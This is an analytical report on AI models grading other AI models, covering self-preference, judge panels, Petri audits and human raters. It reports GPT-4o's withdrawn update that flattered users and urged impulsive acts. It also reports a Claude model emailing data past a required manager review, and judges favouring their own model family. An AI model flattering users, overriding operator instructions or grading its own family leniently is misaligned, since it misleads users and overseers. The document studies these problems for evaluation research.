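
In its repository, Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and argues that the human figure is therefore the better benchmark. That is true only if the people saw a similar mix of pairs. Suppose that two people each call 90% of the pairs even-handed. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement would be a kappa of only 0.17. If they saw more varied pairs and each called 70% of them even-handed, chance agreement would be 58%, and the same 85% would be a kappa of 0.64, which is higher than the figure for GPT-5 and Sonnet. Anthropic gives the human result only as a percentage, which isn't enough to check the claim that models are more consistent than people. Even if the models are more consistent, that doesn't answer the objection to any AI grading political bias,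 because two models can make the same mistake.

The correlations in the last three rows also need caution. They seem to rest on six subjects, and one of these, Llama 4, is far from the rest. A single outlier can change a correlation substantially.

The graders also differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed pairs by hand and described them in the appendix to its *Measuring political bias in Claude*. In some pairs, one reply sounded neutral and helpful but said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, instead of doing what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes rated these pairs as even-handed. It also passed some pairs in which both replies helped but one argued in more depth, with better evidence. Claude marked both kinds as uneven.

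Neither grader is related to Llama, so favouritism towards a related model doesn't explain the split. The graders interpreted the same rubric differently, and Claude's interpretation is closer to Anthropic's published definition. Under that definition, writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other is an example of failure. Someone who replaced Claude with GPT-5 to remove bias would also have loosened the definition of even-handedness, probably without noticing. But Claude may follow the definition so well because Anthropic produced both, in which case its accuracy as a grader and its closeness to the subject have the same source.

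### Mixing judges or excluding relatives

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller ones. According to Apartsin and Aperstein's summary in *CoEval* (2026), the panel could rival the large judge at lower cost and with less bias towards particular models.

Averaging judges' scores reduces bias when the judges' errors point in different directions. In Apartsin and Aperstein's panel of four small or old models, GPT-3.5-turbo gave longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), while SmolLM2, a tiny open model, gave them higher scores (+0.23). The correlation for the panel's average was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all four models had given longer answers higher scores, the average would have been biased the same way. It would also favour undeserved compliments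 if every developer's raters had enjoyed them, so the benefit depends on how much the errors of different developers' judges differ.

Including a judge related to the model being graded in a mixed panel dilutes that judge's error but doesn't remove it. Apartsin and Aperstein's framework, CoEval, can instead exclude every judge from the developer of the model being scored. CoEval lets a user rank models for a particular job without human labels by having models write the test questions, answer them and grade the answers.

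Exclusion has its own drawback, because different subjects then face different judges. Suppose a panel has a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini judge, and all the subjects deserve a 5 on a scale where higher is worse. In the first two columns of numbers below, each judge subtracts 3 points from the scores of related models. In the last two, no judge favours related models, but the Claude judge is harsh and adds 1 point to every score, while the GPT judge is lenient and subtracts 1.

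| Subject | Favouritism, all judges | Favouritism, relatives excluded | Harshness differs, all judges | Harshness differs, relatives excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| GPT | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If judges favour models from their own developer, the full panel overrates models from the three developers that supply judges, and excluding each judge from grading its own developer's models corrects this. If the judges differ only in harshness, the full panel is fair, and exclusion makes GPT look a full point worse than Claude. An evaluator who wants to use exclusion should therefore first measure each judge's harshness on models such as Grok, whose developers have no judge on the panel, and adjust the judge's scores for it before averaging. This works as long as the judges are about as harsh towards Grok as towards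 other models.

When Apartsin and Aperstein dropped the related judges from their own results, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini was both a judge and a candidate in three tests on specialist subjects, and they measured how much more it favoured itself over a rival than the other developers' judges did. The difference was +0.04 in clinical reasoning, −0.04 in legal analysis and −0.04 in questions about drug interactions, so there was no consistent self-preference.

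This is mildly reassuring, but the test had little chance of detecting favouritism. On exam questions with known answers, the judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) agreed on every item, so dropping one could not have changed the scores. The three candidates, all very old models by now, scored 0.963, 0.921 and 0.843 there, too far apart for a shift of 0.016 to reorder them. None of the tasks involved flattery or deception. A judge has much less room to favour a related model when a question has a right answer than when it must decide whether praise was excessive.

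### Choosing the judges that come closest to people

A third design is to choose judges by testing candidates against human ratings, regardless of model family. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* while making Petri's simulated conversations harder to tell from real ones. They needed a judge for a scale that measures how openly the tested model says it suspects a test.

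One member of the team rated 65 transcripts from 1 to 10, and the team compared several judges' scores with those ratings. Some judges scored one scale at a time, while others scored all of Petri's roughly 40 scales in a single pass, as the tool does by default.

| Judge | Rank correlation with the human ratings | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one scale at a time | 0.815 | 1.60 |
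| Average of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one scale at a time | 0.799 | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 5, all scales at once | 0.763 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one scale at a time | 0.701 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.5, all scales at once | 0.490 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.4, one scale at a time | 0.247 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4, all scales at once | 0.162 | 3.08 |

The team chose the average of the scores from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 alone had a slightly higher correlation, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the average had the lowest error of all. The average also depends less on the quirks of one model. Using two judges also helps because judges sometimes refuse to score a transcript, and when one refuses, the team can use the other's score.

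All the judges in the table scored below the human rater on average, by between 0.15 points (Opus 5, scoring one scale at a time) and 2.8 points (GPT-5.4, scoring all scales at once). Averaging the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can't cancel their errors because both tend to score too low, and the pair's average was still 0.44 points below the human rater's.

The human ratings have limits too. The rater didn't see the names of the subject or the judges, except for eight transcripts rated before the team set up the blinding. But the rater did see every judge's score and reasons for each transcript, which may have pulled the ratings towards the judges' scores. The rater was also given only the 72 of 352 transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, and skipped seven of those because they were in languages the rater couldn't assess. If every judge had missed the same sign of suspicion in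 a transcript, the rater would never have seen it, so this check can rank the judges but can't reveal a blind spot they all share.

The candidate judges came only from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the subjects also included Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A Claude subject therefore got half of its score from a judge made by its own developer, while the Gemini subject got none. This did little harm to the study, because it mainly compared ordinary and more realistic audits of the same subject, and steady favouritism would affect both. The same pair of judges would be a poorer choice for ranking Claude against Gemini. Anthropic supplied most of the computing power and employs one of the two senior authors, while three members of the team worked on the study for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

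Ahlqvist and colleagues had good reason to use copies of the subject's own model for several other jobs. These jobs depended on whether the subject itself could spot the test, and a judge from another developer would show only whether a different model could. During a conversation, copies of the subject criticised the auditor's planned next step and picked the version that looked most like real use. To measure realism afterwards, the team showed a copy of the subject one simulated conversation and one real one and asked which was more realistic. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the copy chose the simulated conversation 10% of the time at first and 26% after the team's improvements. The team acknowledges that letting the subject criticise and choose the auditor's steps gives it some influence over its own audit, which a model could in principle abuse, though they saw no sign that any did.

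### A new owner for Petri

In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of its AI test tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in evaluating AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

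The transfer partly answers the complaint about a company evaluating its own models. Another organisation now decides what the standard scenarios and scales contain, and Anthropic can't quietly change them before a launch. The transfer doesn't prevent Claude from grading Claude, because whoever runs the tool still picks the judge. The example command in Meridian Labs' documentation names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the subject. Users can replace any of the three, but people often copy examples, and someone who replaced only the subject with a Claude model would have Claude in all three roles.

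### What outside judges cost

A prompt that developers have refined on one model's mistakes may not suit another model, so a fair trial of an outside judge requires retuning the prompt as well as changing the model name in the command. GPT-5 may have done poorly in the check on Bloom partly because the prompt didn't suit it. Tuning requires human ratings for comparison, and each new judge model may need to be tuned again.

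The graders' scales also need matching. In the political test, Anthropic could read Claude's token probabilities but not GPT-5's, so GPT-5 had to state its verdict directly. On the measure of how often a reply mentions opposing views, the two graders differed so much that Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's answers. This correction is sensible, but it means the agreement on that measure comes partly from fitting one grader to the other.

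An outside judge may also simply be worse. Ahlqvist and colleagues considered GPT-5.4 unusable for their purpose, and adding a poor judge to a panel can do more harm than leaving the seat empty. Apartsin and Aperstein measured how reliable a panel's average was as they added judges, starting with those that agreed best. Two judges reached 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A third brought it down to 0.45 and a fourth to 0.40. The figures follow a standard formula, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between them:

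reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Adding judges raises the result only if *r* does not fall too much. Calculated from the three results, *r* fell from about 0.54 to 0.21 and then to 0.14, so the drop in agreement outweighed the benefit of adding judges.

Choosing or weighting judges by how much they agree can favour judges that share the same errors. CoEval gives more weight to judges that agree with the panel, which works well against random judges. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six random judges to four competent ones, the weighted panel did almost as well as before. But when they added five bad judges that all made the same mistake, those five became the majority, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. A similar problem could arise when judging Claude. The two Claude judges in Petri agreed with each other more than any other pair did, so a rule that rewards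 agreement would tend to keep them and drop a judge from another developer, which is the kind of judge the panel was supposed to add.

A judge from another developer also has that developer's preferences, and a verdict that looks more honest may only reflect them. One of Petri's scales measures whether a subject follows the user when the user's wishes conflict with the developer's instructions. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits, those instructions required a manager to review any report to senior staff. When a vice-president asked for supplier data, Claude Opus 4.8 emailed it to the vice-president directly. Across the more realistic audits, Opus 5 never gave an Opus 4.8 transcript more than 4 on this scale, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 of them 5 or more. Opus 5 typically rated the subject's conduct in those 17 transcripts as admirable.

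A critic of Claude-on-Claude grading would predict this split, but it could also arise if OpenAI's model applies a stricter standard than Anthropic's for when an assistant may depart from its instructions. Running the same comparison on GPT-5.5's transcripts would help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-5.6 Sol became the more lenient judge, family preference would be more likely; if it remained stricter, a difference in standards would be. Averaging the two judges' scores doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a 3 and a 7 make a 5, a score neither judge gave. Somebody has to read the 17 transcripts to find out which judge was right about them.

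## The case for independent human raters

Whoever reads those 17 transcripts will decide which company's standard applies. An Anthropic employee might side with Opus 5, and an OpenAI employee with GPT-5.6 Sol. Supporters of independent human raters want people with no stake in either company to read them, and to do more than settle disagreements between models. In the strongest version of their view, people outside the developer define what counts as slanted, cold or manipulative, and models only apply those definitions to the transcripts that nobody has time to read.

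Supporters of independent human raters make three arguments. First, checking one model judge with another still relies only on models. Second, some verdicts depend on how an answer comes across to people, so people have to give them. Third, a developer's own judge can't settle a dispute about that developer.

### Circularity

Suppose someone doubts Claude's grades and has GPT-5 grade the same replies. Agreement between the two is reassuring only if GPT-5 is a good grader. Checking GPT-5 takes another grader, and if that grader is Gemini, it needs checking too. This can continue for as long as there are models to add, without a person ever reading a reply.

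*aipsy-judge* (2026) argues for independent human raters in the grading of mental-health conversations. Comparing judges shows where they disagree, but a psychologist's ratings are needed to show which judge is closer to right. None of the three leading models the paper tested was reliable enough to grade safety, and it recommends independent evaluation over averaging the judges' scores. The team has an interest in this conclusion because it also offers its own judge, which a psychologist corrected, but the point about comparing judges holds regardless.

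*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In one early trial, Claude Opus played the user, the chatbot and the judge. If Claude has a mistaken idea of how a desperate person talks, the simulated user will talk that way, the chatbot will handle it well, and the judge will approve. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favour its own model, and in the same trials the Claude judge gave its best ratings to GPT-5.

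Defenders of model judges can reply that human judgement is circular too, since only another psychologist can check a psychologist's ratings. This is a fair reply for many questions. If a chatbot leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, the omission is dangerous whoever notices it, and a model might notice it sooner than a doctor. The reply is weaker when the question is how an answer affects people, because people's reactions are part of what the judge is supposed to predict.

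### Authority, and the case of political slant

If most people who receive a reply feel dismissed by it, a judge that scored it as warm was wrong, however carefully it followed the rubric. Political slant is similar. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in statistics, bias means distance from a true value. Political neutrality has no agreed definition, so there is no true value to measure from. Anthropic concedes, about its own even-handedness test, that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

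Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants the public to supply the missing reference point. With Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, he ran the largest study of this kind in 2025. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. Americans then compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and said which way each one leaned. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, about 18 each.

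On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. On average, their ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

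One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, because the death penalty gives people no second chance. Respondents saw this as left-leaning. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and a reader who supports the death penalty would notice these omissions straight away.

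Anthropic's test mostly measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still say "abolish it" whenever someone asks directly what should be done. It would do well on the essay pairs but look slanted in the survey. Something like this may explain Grok's results. Grok 4 came second of six in Anthropic's test. But Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when he and his colleagues repeated their survey with the major models available by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of all. The two tests may have used different versions or settings of Grok, but both results could easily be right.

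All these models are now old. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* covers a test of newer ones, in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, which presented both sides in the other 57%. DeepSeek's result looks very different from its near-neutral rating in 2025, but the model and the questions had changed, and so had the measure, from readers' impressions of an answer to a count of one-sided arguments.

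The survey method has a weakness because, as Hall acknowledges, people can see slant in a true statement and neutrality in a false one. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it answered that this was up to each person to decide. A developer that trained a model only to reduce perceived slant might get more answers like that. When Hall and his colleagues told models to be neutral, the answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", and readers rated them as less slanted and of higher quality. In Anthropic's test, Claude marked some replies down for calling an issue complex when the user had asked for an argument, so the same language can raise a model's score in the survey and lower it in Anthropic's test. The public's reaction is good evidence on questions of value, such as the death penalty, but on questions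 of fact it shows only how the answer comes across.

An answer's rating also depends on who the raters are. Suppose Republicans place an answer 2 points left of neutral and Democrats place it 0.5 points left. A sample split evenly between them puts the answer at 1.25 points left, and a sample with 70% Democrats puts it at 0.95. Researchers can't avoid this choice by using a model judge, because its ratings also assume some neutral point. With a survey, readers can at least see who the respondents were.

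The case for human raters would be weaker if model judges could predict how people would react, but according to Hall, models' ratings of political bias often diverge from those of ordinary Americans. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer comparison, in which three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated the political lean of 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The average of three model judges correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.626, which leaves about 60% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation is surely noise, and the researchers had picked the kind of answer on which their judges agreed least.

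The correlation would also be the same if the judges' ratings were off by a constant amount, for example if they placed neutral further to the left than people do and so passed mildly left-leaning answers as neutral. A judge that learned what counts as neutral from the same training as the subject could make this error. Three people from one lab also don't represent the American public well, so even perfect agreement with them would not have shown that the judges rate answers as the public would.

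### Accountability

Suppose a politician accuses Anthropic of selling a left-wing chatbot, and Anthropic replies that Claude rated itself even-handed in 94% of cases. The politician has no reason to accept that figure, even if it is accurate. Hall compares this to letting students grade their own exams, and says the public is unlikely to trust ratings from the companies under scrutiny. This matters in practice because the Trump administration has tried to require that AI be free of ideological bias, and someone would have to decide whether a given model complies.

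Hall overstates one detail when he says that both Anthropic and OpenAI relied on their own models to judge bias, since Anthropic also had GPT-5 check a sample of Claude's grades. That check doesn't help much with the politician, though, because Anthropic still wrote the rubric, chose the second grader and decided what to publish.

The three arguments support different remedies. Anthropic could break the circle of models judging models by using its own employees as raters, without involving outsiders. It could meet much of the demand for accountability by letting an outside organisation run a model judge, even with no human raters. Only the authority argument requires particular people, those whom the answers affect. Someone who accepts all three arguments will want outside people to set the standard, but someone who accepts only the accountability argument might be satisfied if Meridian Labs,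 which now develops Petri, ran the audits.

Outsiders have interests too. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, and Meta's Llama 4 came last in the Anthropic test he criticises. Nothing suggests that this influenced his findings, and his disclosure lets readers decide for themselves. Independence is a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask what any rater stands to gain from a particular score.

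### Where clinicians and model judges part

Politics has no experts whose judgment everyone accepts, but mental health and medicine come closer to having them. Several teams have had clinicians and model judges rate the same conversations, so we can see where their ratings differ.

The early results for VERA-MH were poor. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations between chatbots and users who might be at risk of suicide, and a model judge applied the same rubric. The judge gave the top rating, "best practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging" 7% of the time, and the judge never did.

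Yet this judge would have passed the usual test of agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other. It matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the aspect of the conversation, while the clinicians matched one another on only 36% to 48%. When people disagree this much, a judge that nearly always gives the top rating can agree with them as often as another person would. The developers noticed the leniency because they also compared how often the judge and the clinicians gave each rating.

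After an earlier study, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rubric, gave the clinicians more training and ran a larger study, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading, and three of them rated each conversation. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. Four model judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority verdict.

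This is strong evidence for model judges, and it comes from people who had found their own earlier judge too lenient. But when most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the judges missed it 15% to 23% of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 missing the most cases and GPT-5.2 the fewest. Sonnet also had the highest overall agreement, so choosing a judge by its alpha would have meant choosing the one that most often missed high potential for harm. GPT-4o's most common disagreement with individual clinicians was seeing potential harm where the clinician saw best practice, so the judges were not uniformly lenient.

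Model judges can also miss a whole category of behaviour. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of whether models give in to patients in simulated emergency care, two physicians and a panel of three model judges labelled 95 conversations. The panel agreed almost perfectly with each physician on when the model had given in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But one physician found 5 conversations in which the model had avoided the issue and the other found 10, while the panel found none. The panel labelled 56% of the conversations appropriate refusals, compared with 50% and 44% for the physicians, so it had evidently counted evasion as appropriate refusal. This error doesn't show up in the test's main result, which is how often models gave in.

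Omissions are harder still, because the judge has to identify something that isn't in the answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could find medical answers that left out important information. One dataset had 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with clinicians' notes on what was missing. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges ranked them correctly between 49% and 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read about 90% of all the answers.

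When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted one about preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Both warnings could be useful, but this case would count as agreement even though the judge missed the gap that worried the clinician.

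DeLucia and colleagues' results probably understate what current judges can do, because their strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025. The judges did a little better, at 50% to 66%, on the other dataset, which was drawn from HealthBench. But GPT-4.1 had applied the physicians' criteria to produce the verdicts treated as human in that dataset, which brings back some of the circularity that a human reference is meant to remove.

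The most recent comparison, *SAFE-Teen* (2026), used much stronger judges. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations with distressed adolescents and recorded their own ratings before they saw the judge's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of the items, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched it on 89%. But for most of those items, the only question was whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. When a criterion did apply and the chatbot's behaviour had to be rated, Sonnet's alpha with the clinicians was 0.66, based on just 58 items. That is respectable agreement on the question people want answered, but it is well below what the 91% suggests.

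### When users preferred the flatterer

The obvious objection to human raters is that people like flattery. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

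Users had influenced the decision in two ways. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before the full release, it also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard automated tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, were less happy. A few said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over this vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By the Sunday after the release, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the old version the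 next day.

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, it blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Both explanations limit the authority argument. Readers' feeling that an answer is slanted is evidence of slant, but a user's delight at a compliment is no evidence against flattery, because flattery is supposed to delight. Manipulation is even harder for its target to judge, since it works best on people who don't notice it. The recipient may therefore be the worst judge of these faults, at least in the moment.

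The episode supports expert raters more than independent ones. The testers who sensed the problem worked for OpenAI, and an outside panel that asked users which version they preferred would have made the same mistake. One correct hunch is also weak evidence, since testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that turned out fine. OpenAI nevertheless promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to block launches over behaviour even when the numbers look good, and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them directly.

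### Users, crowd workers and experts

"Human raters" can mean very different people. The user with the ice-delivery plan would probably have given the assistant's praise a thumbs-up. A crowd worker, someone paid to rate transcripts online, would notice the flattery more easily because they have no pride invested in the plan, but they might miss that its costs leave out the vans. A small-business adviser would probably notice both.

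| Raters | Questions they can answer | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users rating their own conversations | Did the reply do what I wanted? Did I feel listened to? | Flattery they enjoyed, and gaps they didn't know about |
| Crowd workers and survey respondents | How does the reply come across to the public, or to one group within it? | Technical errors, and what the user really needed |
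| Experts | Does the reply meet professional standards? Does it leave out something dangerous? | How the reply comes across to people without their training |

None of them can tell from a transcript whether the user was better off a month later. That takes a follow-up with the user.

Disagreement means different things for different raters. Between the two rounds of VERA-MH, the share of ratings on which clinicians disagreed fell from 57% to 25%, probably because of the clearer rubric and better training. That is progress for experts applying a professional standard. In a survey on slant, training respondents to agree would hide the difference between Republicans and Democrats, which is one of the differences the survey is meant to measure. Even trained experts can disagree sharply, and the most common disagreement among Bentley and colleagues' clinicians was between the best rating and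 the worst. Their rubric makes this likely, because a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating and one clinician may miss a fault that another catches.

Raters are more likely to overlook things in long transcripts. In practice rounds, clinicians were less consistent when rating chatbots that gave longer, more complex replies. Raters may also mistake length for thoroughness, as model judges do. Bentley and colleagues stopped every conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the clinicians' reading time manageable. A Petri transcript of 30,000 tokens is more than five times as long, so the good agreement between clinicians may not hold for transcripts from behavioural audits. A fault that builds up slowly, such as a chatbot's giving in a little more with every turn, might not appear within 4,000 words.

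Hall told Harrison that large surveys cost too much to repeat for every new model. He suggested surveying small groups regularly and training models to predict their answers, though in May 2025 he thought models couldn't yet do this accurately.

Raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. Someone paid by the transcript can paste each one into ChatGPT and copy out the verdict, which the researcher then records as a human rating. Measures of agreement won't reveal this, because raters who all consult the same chatbot will agree closely with each other. They will also agree with a model judge, which would make the judge look better validated than it is. Supervised sessions would prevent most of this, but they cost more. Small groups of clinicians whom the researchers know and train are easier to supervise than thousands of strangers online, but they can't represent the public's views on political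 slant.

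## Do judges favour their own family when quality is held fixed?

The simplest test for self-preference is to have a model compare its own answers with a rival's and count how often it chooses its own. A high count is weak evidence of bias, because the model's answers may be better. If careful readers would prefer them nine times out of ten, a fair judge should too. Researchers therefore need an independent estimate of answer quality to detect bias, and they have tried several.

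### Comparing a judge with reference verdicts

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures judges' bias towards their own answers by comparing their verdicts with those of three models from other families. Two models answered the same 500 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a standard test set for chatbots, and each then picked the better answer to every request. The three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) compared the same answers, and their combined vote was the reference verdict. A judge's bias is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference verdicts give them.

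Chen and colleagues justify the subtraction with a simple model of the judge's choice:

probability of choosing its own answer = σ(quality gap + bias)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The reference verdict should depend only on the quality gap, so the subtraction leaves only the effect of the bias. That effect is largest when the quality gap is small. A bias of 0.3 raises the probability from 60% to 67% when the gap is 0.4, but only from 95% to 96% when the gap is 3. This matters for sycophancy because much excessive praise is borderline.

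Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, which was 2.2 points below the 54.5% from the reference verdicts. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50%, so comparing the two judges without correcting for quality would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

The largest biases were in small models. A version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, while a version with 14 billion overrated its own by only 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models make fairer judges. But a bias as small as 2.1 points is hard to interpret because the reference verdicts also contain errors. When people compared 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with 74 of the reference verdicts, and the reference win rate differed from the human one by 3 points.

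### Adjusting for human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relied on people instead. Their team at Amazon Web Services collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, a mixture of questions and requests for summaries. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers with the same rubric, and the team fitted a regression to the scores. In words, its equation is:

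judge's score = constant + judge's general leniency + (judge's sensitivity × human score) + self-bias if the judge wrote the answer + family bias if a relative wrote it + adjustment for the quality being scored + error

Self-bias is the extra score that a judge gives its own answer over an unrelated model's answer with the same human score. In the paper's illustration, the judge multiplies the human score by a sensitivity of 0.8 and adds a self-bias of 0.25 to its own answers. If people score two answers 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. A judge that overrates every model equally has a self-bias of zero, because the leniency term accounts for the overrating.

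With quality held fixed, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, inflated the scores of both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

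Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate the self-bias at around 0.02. Most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so the bias is about a fifth of that range.

Noisy human ratings can also make a fair judge look biased. These raters agreed little after correction for chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, partly because nearly all the answers deserved high scores. Suppose a fair judge's own answers are better than the others by 0.10, but noise in the human scores lowers the estimated sensitivity from 1 to 0.6. The regression then counts 0.06 of the difference as quality and the other 0.04 as self-bias. A model with poor answers would seem to mark itself down for the same reason.

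The published results look like this, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models and Llama 3 8B was among the weakest. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They repeated the analysis with scores from judges in a family they had left out of the comparison and found much the same pattern, so noise in the human ratings is probably not the whole explanation.

### Swapping in another model's inferior answer

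A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also look biased. If a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it judges by picking at random, it will give its own answers half the wins. That is 42 points too many, which is very close to the figure for the tiny Qwen model. But it would overrate any other equally weak model by the same amount.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate poor judgement from favouritism. They begin by splitting a judge's votes for itself into earned and unearned credit. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better than the rival's. Let *e* be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer on those questions, and *u* the average probability that it does so when the rival's answer is better. The judge's overall vote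 for itself is then

*a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

and its bias is this total minus *a*, the share of votes it deserves. Rearranging gives

bias = (1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *e*)

Unearned credit is (1 − *a*) × *u*, and unrecognised merit is *a* × (1 − *e*). If *a* is 0.60, *e* is 0.80 and *u* is 0.45, the judge gives itself 66% of the vote when it deserves 60%. This bias of 6 percentage points is 18 points of unearned credit minus 12 points of unrecognised merit. A judge could therefore have no bias by this measure and still give itself many undeserved wins, if it missed as many deserved ones.

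Only unearned votes, those a judge gives to its own losing answers, can show favouritism towards inferior answers, so Roytburg and colleagues measured these votes against a control. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a rival's, found other models whose answers had lost to the same rival answer, and had the judge compare those answers with the rival's. If a judge votes for its own losing answer 45% of the time and for another model's losing answer 40% of the time, at most 5 of the 45 percentage points are self-preference, and the other 40 are bad judging.

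For each question, let *d* be the judge's probability of voting for its own losing answer minus its probability of voting for the other model's. The test statistic is the usual one for paired data:

t = mean of *d* / (standard deviation of *d* / √N)

where N is the number of questions. An average difference of 5 points with a standard deviation of 30 gives a t of 3.3 over 400 questions, which is strong evidence of self-preference. Over 25 questions it gives 0.8, which is no evidence either way.

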